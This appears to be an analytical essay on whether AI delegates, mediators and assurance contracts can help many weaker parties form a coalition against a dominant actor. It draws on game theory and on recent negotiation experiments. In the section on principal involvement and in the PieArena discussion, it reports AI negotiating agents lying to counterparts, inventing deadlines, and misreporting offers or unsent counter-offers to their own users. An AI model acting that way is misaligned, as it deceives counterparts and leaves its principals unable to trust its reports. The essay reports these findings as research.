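# AI negotiators, conditional commitments and automated compliance checks in coalitions against a dominant actor

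## Why large coalitions fail, and what AI tools are said to change

Weaker parties have long tried to form coalitions against a stronger one, as when small states unite against an empire, workers against a large employer, or growers against the only buyer in their district. Members of a coalition agree to share the burden of checking the stronger party. Many firms, organisations, states and individuals (the AI holders) now control capable AI systems, and one actor (the dominant actor) may come to have more AI, money or force than any of them. To check it, the holders might pool computing power for a rival service, refuse to sell it data, or pay jointly for a legal challenge. If the effort works, every holder benefits, including those who contributed nothing.

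*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) calls on the people and firms who produce information to bargain jointly with the companies that build AI from it. The law may be the most basic obstacle, because authorities could treat bargaining on that scale as anticompetitive. Producers who fear an antitrust case may never organise, even though each is far weaker than the AI companies.

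Even if the law were favourable, three obstacles would remain. The members have to agree on what each will contribute, for what purpose, and who may stay out. They have to make their promises binding, because a promise that seemed sensible at signing can seem too burdensome when it comes due. And someone has to check that members keep their promises, which is hard when the contribution is a refusal to trade or work done inside a private data centre.

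### One hundred holders, sixty needed

The following example, used throughout, illustrates these obstacles. One hundred AI holders face one dominant actor. Each holder that contributes to a joint effort gives up 1 unit, which it does not get back if the effort fails. The effort succeeds if at least 60 holders contribute. Success is worth 3 units to every holder, whether or not it contributed.

With sixty contributors the group spends 60 and gains 300, a surplus of 240. With fifty-nine it spends 59 and gains nothing. Each holder's best choice depends on how many of the other 99 contribute:

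| Others who contribute | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | −1 | 0 | stay out |
| exactly 59 | 2 | 0 | join |
| 60 or more | 2 | 3 | stay out |

A holder gains from joining only when exactly 59 others contribute, because its choice then decides whether the coalition reaches its threshold. If q is the chance of being pivotal in this way, joining brings an expected gain of 3q and a guaranteed cost of 1, so a holder who cares only about its own payoff joins only if q is above one third.

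The game is a standard one. Palfrey and Rosenthal, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, introduced it in 1984, and Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, worked out what happens to it as the group grows. Suppose each of the other 99 holders joins independently with probability p. Then

q = C(99, 59) × p^59 × (1 − p)^40,

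where C(99, 59) is the number of ways to pick 59 holders out of 99. This chance is highest when p is 59/99, or about 0.6, and even there it comes to only about 8 per cent. No value of p lifts it to the one third that a holder needs. If all holders reason alike and cannot tell each other apart, the only equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone) is that nobody contributes. Success would have to be worth more than about 12 to each holder, instead of 3, before any other equilibrium of that kind appeared.

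Larger groups make this worse, even when the costs, the benefits and the rule that three fifths must contribute stay the same. In a group of five, a holder's chance of being pivotal can reach 37.5 per cent, which is enough for an equilibrium in which each holder joins with probability 0.62 and the effort succeeds about 72 per cent of the time. In a group of ten the chance peaks at 26 per cent, which is too low for such an equilibrium, and in a group of 10,000 it peaks below 1 per cent. Nöldeke and Peña prove a related result for a threshold that stays fixed as the group grows. In the best equilibrium where everyone follows the same strategy, both the expected payoff and the chance of success fall with each added member. In one of their examples, where six contributors are enough and contributing costs a fifth of the benefit, cooperation disappears once the group has more than 22 members.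 They read this as support for the economist Mancur Olson, who wrote in 1965 that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

The result depends on the assumption that holders cannot sort themselves into roles. If they can, there are more than 10^28 good outcomes, because any set of exactly sixty contributors is an equilibrium. Each of the sixty is pivotal and would lose by leaving, and each of the other forty is content to stay out. But the sixty end up with 2 each and the forty with 3, so everyone would rather be one of the forty, and without talks the holders have no way to settle on one set. A negotiator could help them choose one.

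Nobody moves first, because a holder who does contributes 1 at once and then depends on 59 others, while a holder who waits loses nothing if the effort fails and saves 1 if it succeeds. In theory, a fixed, public order of moves would break the deadlock. The first forty holders would decline, and the last sixty would contribute because each would then be indispensable. This works only if each contributor trusts everyone still to come to act sensibly, and if someone has the authority to impose the order. The last sixty would have reason to question that order, since it spares the first forty from contributing.

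Real holders would not know the threshold either, since it depends on the dominant actor's strength and resolve. McBride (2003) found in theory that a little uncertainty about the threshold raises participation when success is worth enough to each member and lowers it when the benefit is small.

### Free-riding and lack of assurance

Holders stay out for two different reasons, which call for different remedies. Free-riders expect enough others to join, so they keep their 1 and still enjoy what the coalition achieves. Holders who lack assurance would join if they were sure of the others, but fear contributing 1 for nothing.

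Raising the threshold to 100 separates them. Nobody can free-ride, because one absence makes the effort fail, and if the other 99 contribute, joining yields 2 and staying out yields 0. Nöldeke and Peña identify this case with the assurance problem that Amartya Sen described in 1967. Everybody joining is an equilibrium, but so is nobody joining. The first is fragile, because joining is worthwhile for a holder only if there is a better than one-in-three chance that all 99 others will contribute. If they decide independently, each must be about 98.9 per cent likely to contribute.

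Credible information about what others will do can give holders the assurance they lack. But it can also make free-riding worse, because a holder who learns that sixty others are certain to pay also learns that its own money is unnecessary. An assurance contract, under which the coalition refunds pledges if too few holders sign, removes the risk of paying for nothing, but a holder can still save money by staying out when enough others have signed.

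In the original example both motives operate at once, and they return after the coalition has formed. Suppose exactly sixty holders sign, and each delivers with probability 0.99, failing only because of an accident, a bankruptcy or a change of government. All sixty deliver only 55 per cent of the time. A prudent coalition therefore signs up extra members. With 65, at least sixty deliver more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But the chance that one member's lapse would sink the effort is then only about 0.04 per cent, so a member who could cheat unseen would save 1 at almost no risk. A large coalition therefore needs enforcement and checks even when every member wanted it to succeed at the outset.

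*The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), a paper on how groups form around a central manager, cites similar evidence from earlier work outside AI, on fishers who could share costs by forming groups. When monitoring was inexpensive, they often formed one coalition of everybody. Without monitoring, in a fully decentralised setting, they formed many more coalitions, which were significantly smaller. The fishers faced no stronger opponent trying to divide them, so the finding concerns the cost of monitoring and doesn't show how a coalition would fare under attack.

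### Transaction costs and the hopeful claim

Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms, and checking and enforcing a deal. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Ronald Coase (1991) listed negotiating, drawing up contracts, making inspections and settling disputes, which closely match the obstacles above.

These costs can exceed a coalition's surplus. If each of the 100 holders had to settle terms separately with every other holder, there would be 4,950 conversations. At 0.05 each, a twentieth of one contribution, they would cost 247.5 in total, more than the 240 that success would bring. With 10,000 holders there would be about 50 million pairs, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size, while the surplus grows only in proportion to it. If one central party instead spoke to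 each of the 100 holders once, at the same cost per conversation, the total would be 5.

The hopeful argument starts from the Coase theorem. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) considered activities that harm others, such as pollution. As he later summarised it, if transaction costs were zero, the parties would negotiate the arrangement that maximises wealth, whoever held the legal rights at the start. He saw this as a "stepping stone" to studying a world with positive transaction costs, where he stressed that the legal system has a profound effect on what people can achieve by bargaining.

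Coase had earlier used the same costs to explain why firms exist. Inside a firm, a manager can give an instruction where the market would need a contract. A dominant actor that is one company or one government already has this advantage, because it can move its resources by command while its opponents must bargain over every contribution. A general fall in transaction costs should therefore help the opponents more, if bargaining is what held them back.

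In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier makes the most vivid case that AI will bring about such a fall. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He divides transaction costs into discovery, negotiation and enforcement, and he expects personal AI agents to shrink all three, so that legal work which costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. These agents are AI delegates, systems that each negotiate for one party, called the principal. In his central example, a factory proposes to raise its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a bargaining coalition "in a nanosecond" and name one collective price for accepting the pollution. He explains how the bargaining could work in a similar case, where homeowners face a developer. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it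 offer. Everyone is paid at a common price, so a homeowner who overstates their minimum risks losing the deal without raising their own share. Much of the enforcement would come from reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a third party or program holds the money until the terms are met.

Krier's residents have an easier task than the hundred holders, because the factory must buy their consent and each resident who joins receives a payment. If the law instead gave the factory a right to pollute, the residents would have to raise money to buy it off, and the cleaner air would reach those who paid and those who did not. The holders face the same free-riding problem, and quick communication does not solve it. Krier grants that the starting allocation of rights decides who ends up richer, but he holds that the bargaining machinery "runs either way". It works for a group that must pay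 only if something also deals with free-riding.

He also concedes that a court has to enforce the contracts, and that those with political power can renege, since nobody outside can enforce a contract against the sovereign. He hopes that public prices and automated auditing would discourage reneging. For a coalition whose opponent is a state, or a firm that a state protects, this is the more serious limit, because the opponent may control the enforcer.

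The case for coordination tools extends beyond coalitions. AI systems can read and compare large amounts of material quickly, which makes talks among many parties more manageable, and a trusted AI intermediary could examine sensitive records and report its conclusion without sharing them. Designers envision tools for quickly facilitating group decisions, automating negotiation, providing low-cost arbitration, matching parties who do not know of each other, and confidentially monitoring agreements. The expected benefits include higher productivity, fewer wars, better public oversight of institutions, and large groups that can avoid exploitation by a few. AI developers under competitive pressure might also find it easier to agree on caution. Advocates acknowledge that the same tools could serve cartels and plotters.

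Economists studying AI agents in markets are more guarded. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect the agents to lower the costs of search, communication and contracting, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to read. They leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Congestion could hinder a coalition too. If each of 100 delegates can effortlessly draft ten rival agreements, the holders face a thousand drafts and must still agree on one.

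*Scaling Trust*, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has nearly £50m of public money to fund tools and research for AI agents that coordinate securely on people's behalf. Its aims include networks that pursue collective goals. Its founding thesis states without qualification that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs, and the second version, by the programme's director Obadia (2026), keeps that wording. The first version, however, listed commitment devices and identity for agents among the things ARIA did not expect to fund, calling them important but beyond the programme's scope. A coalition would need commitment devices to hold members to their pledges and agent identity to know how many members it really has.

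Results so far come from very small groups. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, from a short ARIA-funded project, reports that two AI agents can negotiate a contract and enforce it as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out the agreed terms automatically. His next goal is agreements among 10, 100 or 1,000 agents. ARIA plans to open its Arena, a public testing ground for secure coordination between agents, in early 2027.

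### The argument in five premises

The claim that AI tools will let the many check the dominant actor depends on five premises, which the following sections test in turn.

1. AI makes agreement cheap. Delegates, or an AI mediator (a neutral system that hears each side privately and proposes terms), can bring a hundred holders to one text, including who pays, for a small part of the 240 at stake.
2. Conditional pledges overcome the reluctance to join. Holders who would never go first will sign a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act that takes effect only if stated others act too.
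3. Members can make their promises binding, so that a pledge holds on the day when breaking it would save 1.
4. The coalition can check compliance at a tolerable cost, and without forcing members to expose their secrets to each other or to the dominant actor.
5. The dominant actor does not gain as much or more from the same tools, whether by bargaining more skilfully, by making counter-offers to individual members, or by infiltrating the coalition with fake members, identities that it secretly controls.

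The premises carry different risks. If agreement stays slow or checks stay weak, the holders are roughly where they are today, minus what they spent trying. If the fifth premise fails, they could end up worse off than if they had never organised, because they would have put their plans, pledges and perhaps secrets into a system that their opponent can use better than they can.

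## AI delegates and mediators: can they bring many parties to agreement?

The first premise, that AI makes agreement easy to reach, requires a procedure for getting a hundred holders to agree on one text. One option is to give each holder its own AI delegate and have all the delegates deal with a single AI mediator. Human mediators already work similarly. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, describe mediation as a voluntary, private process in which a neutral mediator helps the parties reach their own settlement.

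### From private wishes to one text

Each delegate first asks its holder what the holder could contribute, what success would be worth to it, which terms it would refuse, and which decisions it wants to keep for itself. People find such questions hard. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people played the seller in an online dispute and divided 100 points among four issues according to how much each mattered to them. When the sellers restated their preferences after the talks, their new answers matched the old ones only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order. A delegate that interviews its holder only once may therefore negotiate for preferences the holder no longer has.

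The mediator then hears every delegate in private, and it can hear them all at once. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents a system that can prepare all the negotiators separately and at the same time, with little delay or cost. In private, a holder can admit things it would hide from other members, for instance that it rents its servers from the dominant actor or could afford twice its share.

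The mediator can use these admissions when it searches for terms. Suppose thirty of the hundred holders have no spare computing power, so that a contribution costs them 2 units instead of 1. Picking sixty contributors at random would cost the coalition 78 units on average, but a mediator that knows who the thirty are can choose all sixty from the other seventy, which lowers the total to 60. The forty who contribute no computing power can each pay 0.6 in money, which raises 24 and gives each contributor 0.4 back. All hundred holders then bear a cost of 0.6 and gain 2.4.

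The mediator sends this draft to the delegates, revises it in response to their objections, and asks the holders to approve the result. The chance of agreement depends on how the text specifies the contributors. If it names sixty, and each is independently 95 per cent likely to approve, all sixty approve less than 5 per cent of the time. If the text instead requires any sixty of the seventy suitable holders, at least sixty approve more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

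A mediator also replaces the 4,950 conversations between pairs of holders with 100, so five rounds of drafting take 500 conversations instead of 24,750. The main reason to use one now, though, is that bargains between pairs would have to fit together, and what one holder offers another depends on what the other 98 are doing. A mediator gives everybody the same draft to answer. Saving money on conversations matters less than it used to. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) puts the average computing cost of a thousand simple two-party negotiations at $0.39 to $0.70, using a small model. At those rates, all 4,950 pairs could negotiate for less than $4.

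Relying on one mediator is risky if it runs on the same underlying model as most of the delegates. They will tend to misjudge the same kinds of conflict, and no one in the talks will be well placed to notice.

### What AI agents achieve in two-party deals

Most of the evidence on AI negotiators comes from deals between two parties. In a competition organised by Vaccaro and colleagues, 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair or the terms of a rental or job. The researchers then rated each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance. Warm agents closed deals more often, which earned them more points overall in the cases with several issues. When they did reach a deal, though, warm agents took less and dominant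 agents took more. The agent that earned the most points in the multi-issue cases prepared at length before it spoke, working out its own limits and the other side's likely priorities.

A coalition needs delegates that close deals, but each holder may prefer one that claims a large share. If everyone picks a tough delegate, the group could reach fewer agreements than if everyone had picked a warm one. The competition may overstate this problem because its agents met only once, whereas members of a coalition expect to deal with each other again.

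*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents against students who were finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. In 68 sessions over the price of a property, OpenAI's GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the surplus. In 40 sessions over a job offer with seven issues, for which the students had just been coached, the students took 53.8 per cent, a lead too small to be statistically significant. These figures exclude sessions that ended without a deal.

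The agents varied considerably in how well they increased the total value. When two copies of GPT-5 negotiated a different job offer, they scored 0.96 on a normalised measure of joint surplus, compared with 0.87 for 23 pairs of students. Several other models did worse than the students unless the researchers added planning steps. Many agents also lied. In talks between different AI models, the lie rate was about 11 per cent for Grok 4 and about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and an agent that lied more than its opponent tended to take a larger share.

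Supply-chain bargaining allows a stricter test, because the results can be compared with a theoretical benchmark. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models bargain over a quantity of goods and a payment, with a buyer who knew the level of demand and a seller who did not. Their benchmark was a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and draws the correct inferences from the other's offers. In 9,840 negotiations, the agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible surplus, ignoring delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. When each extra round reduced the value of the deal, delay wasted 21 to 34 per cent of the largest possible surplus.

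Liang and Xu treat that loss as a stress test, since agents can exchange offers in seconds. In a coalition, the real delay would come from the holders. If a delegate has to take each draft to a board that meets monthly, three rounds take three months.

Their results on errors are more troubling. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. At close to the weakest group's rate, a coalition of a hundred would include members who had signed against their own interest and would soon want to leave. An automatic check that a deal is profitable would catch many such cases, but only if each member had told its delegate what the deal was worth.

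Liang and Xu could also tell an agent how patient to be, regardless of how much delay hurt its principal. This instruction accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that their design explained. A holder could therefore win better terms by telling its delegate to act patient, but if all hundred holders did so, the talks would slow down.

So far, knowing the other side's preferences has done little to help AI delegates find better bargains. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI buyers and sellers negotiate a car sale with ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. They ran 100 trials in each of four conditions, giving a ranked summary of the other side's preferences to neither party, to the buyer, to the seller or to both. The agents' recorded reasoning showed that they understood the summaries early and accurately.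 Yet when only the seller had a summary, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither had one. Sellers gave buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. When both sides had summaries, their combined gain rose by less than 5 per cent. The first price anyone named predicted the final agreement much better than the parties' actual priorities did. Forcing the agents to write down what they would give and ask for in exchange did not make the agreements more efficient.

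This weakness strengthens the case for a mediator. A delegate that understands its counterpart but can't use that knowledge to find a trade could pass its preferences to a system that searches for trades directly. Hale and Gratch tested something close to this with 164 human sellers, who faced an AI buyer with an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators, who were novices recruited online, and it suggested more trade-offs. Its advantage on joint gains was weaker, with only marginal evidence that it did better in disputes where trade-offs could produce larger gains. The platform also showed it both sides' stated preferences, which a coalition's mediator might not have.

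### How much should the principal take part?

Holders could respond to these failings by staying involved while their delegates negotiate. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested the effect of this involvement in 11,200 runs across seven two-party games and eight models. In one condition, the agent worked from a written description of its principal's wishes. In the other, it could consult a user, played by another AI model, who had to approve the final deal.

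Agents with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. When the user was consulted at the start and then gave only stock replies, the gain was 7.0 per cent. When the user gave only stock replies throughout, there was no gain, so the benefit came from what the user told the agent.

The gains were largest where two parties divided a fixed sum or haggled over a price, which means much of the gain came at the other party's expense. In the two games where both parties can gain by swapping items they value differently, consultation made no significant difference. Only one side had a user in these experiments, so if every holder in a coalition consulted its delegate closely, many of the gains might cancel out.

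Consultation also roughly doubled misbehaviour towards the other side, such as false claims about the state of the talks or invented deadlines. In 14.3 per cent of games, agents also misbehaved towards their own users, for example by misreporting an offer or claiming to have sent a counter-offer they had not sent. This happened even when users gave only stock replies, and it did not improve results. The holders approve the final text based on what their delegates tell them, so they would do well to read the mediator's draft themselves.

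In all these tests, the researchers, or the participants at their request, simplified each party's wishes to points or a formula. *PieArena* acknowledges that people often struggle to state their preferences this way, and may refuse to put some things, such as money and safety, on one scale. A holder deciding how much it would pay to check a dominant actor faces that kind of choice.

### Tests with three parties or more

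Fewer tests have involved groups. The best-known precedent is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team described in 2024. It took the opinions of small groups of people in Britain on political questions, drafted a common statement for each group, and revised the draft after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not. However, they agreed only on the wording of a statement and did not commit to pay for anything.

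*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 groups of three people traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. On every turn a player could act alone or use an AI. Depending on the game, the AI recommended a move, commented on the player's plan, or acted as a delegate whose decision the player could not veto. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had achieved about 54 per cent of the largest possible gain. Access to a delegate added roughly 8 percentage points, and the other forms of help added little. The evidence for the delegate's effect is suggestive at best, because the p-value of 0.034 rose to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help.

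About half of the delegates' advantage went to players who had not used them, because the delegates made offers that suited other players too. So a coalition might not need every member to have a capable delegate. But players preferred the adviser even though the delegate earned them more, and holders with far more than a few dollars at stake may be even more reluctant to give up control.

*ProMediate*, a 2025 test of AI mediators in multi-party talks, covers six scenarios with five runs of each. It measures how far the parties' views converge, how efficiently the talks move through their topics, and how well and how quickly the mediator steps in. Measuring convergence is useful while the parties are drafting a text, but it doesn't show who would sign one that requires them to give something up. Researchers have paid even less attention to who joins a coalition. According to *Coalition Formation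 in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), they have studied language models at length in two-player games but hardly at all in forming coalitions. The paper cites another study whose authors acknowledge that their groups of two or three agents were too small to examine coalition formation.

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the holders' problem. In its games, players make binding commitments one pair at a time, and some goals yield a reward only when every required commitment is in place. Some of the games are drawn from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise. Before accepting a deal, a player has to estimate what it will be worth once all the later deals are done. The paper compares several ways of estimating this, and none did best in every kind of game.

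The example of the hundred holders shows why the estimate matters. A delegate that counts only immediate gains treats the first 59 contributions as losses and never starts, which is the assurance problem. The free-rider problem arises when a delegate assumes good outcomes will happen anyway, because it then expects sixty others to contribute and stays out.

The players in Benac and colleagues' tests were calculating programs with full information about each other's preferences, so the results are weak evidence of how language-model delegates would perform. The delegates in the other experiments faced one or two counterparts at a time. Marro's planned tests with larger groups would begin to provide the missing evidence.

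### Why holders would understate their stakes

In a real coalition, each holder would privately know how much it stands to gain from checking the dominant actor. It would have a reason to understate this, since a holder that seems to care little can hope to contribute little. Economists have worked out how much damage such understatement does, and their results apply equally to AI and human mediators.

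In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered one seller and one buyer bargaining over a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but only the range and probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent and their ranges overlap. Both parties care only about their expected gain, either may walk away, and no outsider supplies money. They proved that under these conditions no procedure can both leave each party willing to take part and produce a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The proof covers every procedure, including those with more rounds, faster communication or a more capable mediator, because any bargaining game can be redescribed as private reports to a mediator who applies a fixed rule.

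Suppose the buyer's and seller's values each lie between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Under one of the best available rules, each side submits a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. When each side expects the other to shade its price, a buyer who values the object at 0.6 does best to bid about 0.48 and a seller who values it at 0.4 does best to ask about 0.52, so a deal worth 0.2 falls through. Trades happen only if they are worth at least 0.25, and on average the parties lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

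The result is much worse for large groups. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that as a group grows, the chance that a shared project goes ahead can fall towards zero under any procedure, even when the project's benefits almost certainly exceed its cost. In their model, the project benefits every member, and its cost rises in proportion to the group's size. Values are again private and independent, and some members may value the project at less than their share of its cost. The members must cover the cost themselves, and any of them can stop the project by refusing.

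To see how fast this happens, suppose each member values success at either 0 or 3, with equal probability, and the project costs 1 per member.

| Members | Chance that the project is worth its cost | Chance that it goes ahead under the best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 36% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

A member who values success at 3 can always claim to value it at 0 and pay nothing. The most it will pay for being honest is therefore 3 times the amount by which its honest answer raises the chance that the project goes ahead. Suppose there are two members, each equally likely to value success at 3 or 0, and the project goes ahead if at least one reports 3. An honest report of 3 raises the chance from a half to certainty, so a member who values success at 3 will pay up to 1.5. The pair then pays up to 1.5 on average, which exactly covers the average cost, since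 there is a 75 per cent chance of spending 2.

With a hundred members, one member's answer can raise the chance that the project goes ahead by at most about 8 percentage points, because a single answer so rarely decides the outcome. A high-value member will therefore pay no more than 0.24, and the group will collect at most about 12 on average. Since the project costs 100, it can go ahead no more than 12 per cent of the time. An exact calculation shows that under the best rule it goes ahead only about once in a thousand times.

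Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem assumes that any member can stop the project, so a member that refuses goes without it. The holders' position is harder, because a holder that refuses to join a coalition may still benefit from what the others achieve.

Krier's 10,000 residents could face the same obstacle if any one of them could block the factory and the factory could not afford to pay everyone the most that any resident might plausibly require to agree. In that case, his take-it-or-leave-it offer would often fail.

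The result depends on the rising cost. If the hundred members wanted to fund a legal challenge that cost 10 in total, it would go ahead about 81 per cent of the time under the best rule. A coalition that needs money for one court case is therefore much better placed than one that needs most of its members to give up trade with the dominant actor.

### How much of the loss can a coalition recover?

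One reply is to have a trusted AI intermediary, of the kind that Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes, check what members claim. If a mediator could verify how much each member in the example values success, it would charge nothing to those who value it at 0 and divide the cost among the rest. If fifty members valued it at 3, each would pay 2, for a net gain of 1. The project could go ahead whenever at least 34 members valued it at 3, which is almost always.

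Members with low stakes would volunteer the evidence to be excused from paying, so the mediator could presume that anyone who declined had a high stake, without forcing anyone to open its books. This works only if members with low stakes can easily prove it, and records are better evidence of costs than of stakes. Invoices can establish what a holder spends on computing power, but its loss if the dominant actor went unchecked is a forecast, which the holder can skew without falsifying any documents. Holders would also have to trust a confidential AI auditor with some of their most sensitive records.

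Other defenders of AI negotiation accept the theorems but argue that the loss is small in practice. They have a good case for ordinary trade. The two-party loss above was 16 per cent, and it shrinks as more buyers and sellers enter a market, because a trader who asks too much or offers too little loses the deal to someone else. Some of a coalition's decisions resemble ordinary trade, such as which holders of computing power will supply it and what the others will pay them. Raising the money is different, because each member's honesty matters less to the outcome as the coalition grows. A rule that works well enough for five parties may therefore be useless for a hundred.

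The theorems also assume that everyone calculates well, which AI delegates do not yet do. The sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from their useful private information. But understating a stake is much simpler than devising a ten-term trade, and in *PieArena* the agents that lied more than their opponents already tended to do better. A holder can also instruct its delegate to understate its stake, and a coalition that relied on its delegates being naive would weaken as they improved.

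The assumption that members' values are independent is easier to challenge. Holders who face the same dominant actor will often have similar stakes, so a mediator could compare one holder's claim with similar holders' claims. Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that an auctioneer can, in theory, use correlated values to give every bidder an incentive to report honestly. Their schemes may require a bidder to accept large losses when the other reports contradict its own, and few holders would agree to that.

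The most practical way to avoid the collapse is to choose terms that make the private information irrelevant. The collapse happens only if some members value success at less than their share of the cost. In the original example, everyone knows that every holder gains 3 from success, so a mediator could request 1 from each holder without asking about its stake. In other cases, it could look for similar terms by keeping the project small, inviting only holders who are sure to gain, or setting lower shares for those with visibly less at risk. Under such terms, every holder would accept if a refusal stopped the project. In practice, the others can go ahead without a holder that refuses, so it can still hope to gain the 3 while they pay.

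## Assurance contracts: pledges that bind only if enough others join

Even if a mediator made bargaining free, a holder could still do better by staying away. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that earlier accounts of the Coase theorem had overlooked this choice. In their view, an agreement is fully voluntary only if people may also decline to bargain, so they described a two-stage game. First, everyone decides independently whether to take part. Then the participants bargain without cost, and nobody can make the rest pay.

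Suppose the hundred holders play this game and 70 turn up. They choose sixty contributors, split the cost of 60 equally and end up with about 2.14 each. Any one of them would have had 3 by staying at home, because the other 69 would have gone ahead anyway. A holder gains by turning up only if fewer than sixty would have come otherwise. If all the holders reason alike and decide independently, each turns up with probability 0.52 in the best equilibrium, and sixty or more do so only about 7 per cent of the time.

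Dixit and Olson found that outcomes in their model ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and that even very small transaction costs upset the efficient one. Healy (2007) summarises their result as showing that the chance of an efficient outcome also drops as players are added. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, found that laboratory groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly when there were more players. Letting the players talk beforehand did little to help. AI delegates that only maximise their principals' payoffs might follow the theory more closely than Hong and Lim's subjects did.

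Dixit and Olson's remedy was a form of coercion, which equals cannot easily apply to one another. Assurance contracts are meant to secure cooperation without coercion.

### What the contract changes

An assurance contract binds its signers only if enough others sign, and otherwise refunds them. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town facing a flood. Only a dike six feet high will hold back the river, so the mayor announces that work will begin only if enough volunteers gather at the town hall. Nobody then risks wasting effort on a dike that turns out too low.

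A contract with a threshold of sixty changes one payoff in the original table for the hundred holders. A holder that signs when too few others sign gets 0 instead of −1.

| Others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| exactly 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 60 or more | 2 | 3 |

Let b be the benefit of success to each holder, c the cost of contributing, K the threshold and X the number of others who sign. Signing pays when

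(b − c) × P(X = K − 1) > c × P(X ≥ K).

The left side is what a holder gains when its signature is pivotal, and the right side is what it wastes when enough others sign without it. Cases where the contract fails don't appear because the holder loses nothing in them. Without the contract, signing was worthwhile only if a holder had at least a one-in-three chance of being pivotal, which was impossible. With the contract, it needs that chance only among the cases where at least 59 others sign. This is possible, and it gives an equilibrium in which each holder signs with probability 0.52 and the coalition succeeds about 6 per cent of the time.

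This is better than never succeeding, but signing usually has some cost, if only the time to read the contract, and a cost of 0.5% of a contribution is enough to eliminate that equilibrium. Then either nobody signs, because a lone signer would bear that cost for nothing, or exactly sixty holders sign. In the second case, the holders still have to settle which sixty, as in the original game.

Raising the threshold to all 100 would again end the free-riding, and the refund would make signing safe, but any one holder could then block the deal. If each holder independently has a 99 per cent chance of signing, all 100 sign only 37 per cent of the time, and a holder who knows the other 99 are waiting can demand a lot in return for signing. Lowering the threshold to 95 would let the deal go ahead despite five refusals, but it would also give five holders a reason to refuse.

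A threshold of 100 also has a credibility problem, because the effort needs only 60 contributors. If 99 holders sign and one refuses, the 99 would do better to write a new contract without the holdout than to give up. A holder who foresees this can safely refuse, so the high threshold works only if the signers can bind themselves not to try again.

### Paying people for a failed deal

Tabarrok proposed adding a refund bonus. An organiser offers every member of the group the same contract. If at least K accept, each pays a set price and the organiser carries out the project. If fewer accept, the organiser pays each of them a bonus, F. Tabarrok called this a dominant assurance contract. With the bonus, signing pays when

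(b − c) × P(X = K − 1) + F × P(X < K − 1) > c × P(X ≥ K).

The bonus removes the outcomes in which the contract fails because everyone expects it to fail. A holder who is sure that too few will sign can now collect F by signing. When holders can sort themselves into signers and non-signers, the only outcomes left are those in which exactly K sign. If K is the whole group, signing is the better choice whatever the others do, so the organiser never pays a bonus. Tabarrok compared this to deposit insurance, where a promise to repay depositors in full prevents the bank runs that would trigger repayment.

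The holders may have no way to sort themselves into roles, however, and then the bonus does get paid. With a threshold of sixty and independent choices, the formula gives these results:

| Bonus per signer | Chance that each holder signs | Chance of success | Average payout by the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 6% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 23% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 46% | 15 |
| 1 | 61% | 59% | 23 |

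A bonus worth a tenth of a contribution nearly quadruples the chance of success, and further increases in the bonus raise it by less and less. Even with a bonus as large as the contribution, the chance of failure is 41 per cent.

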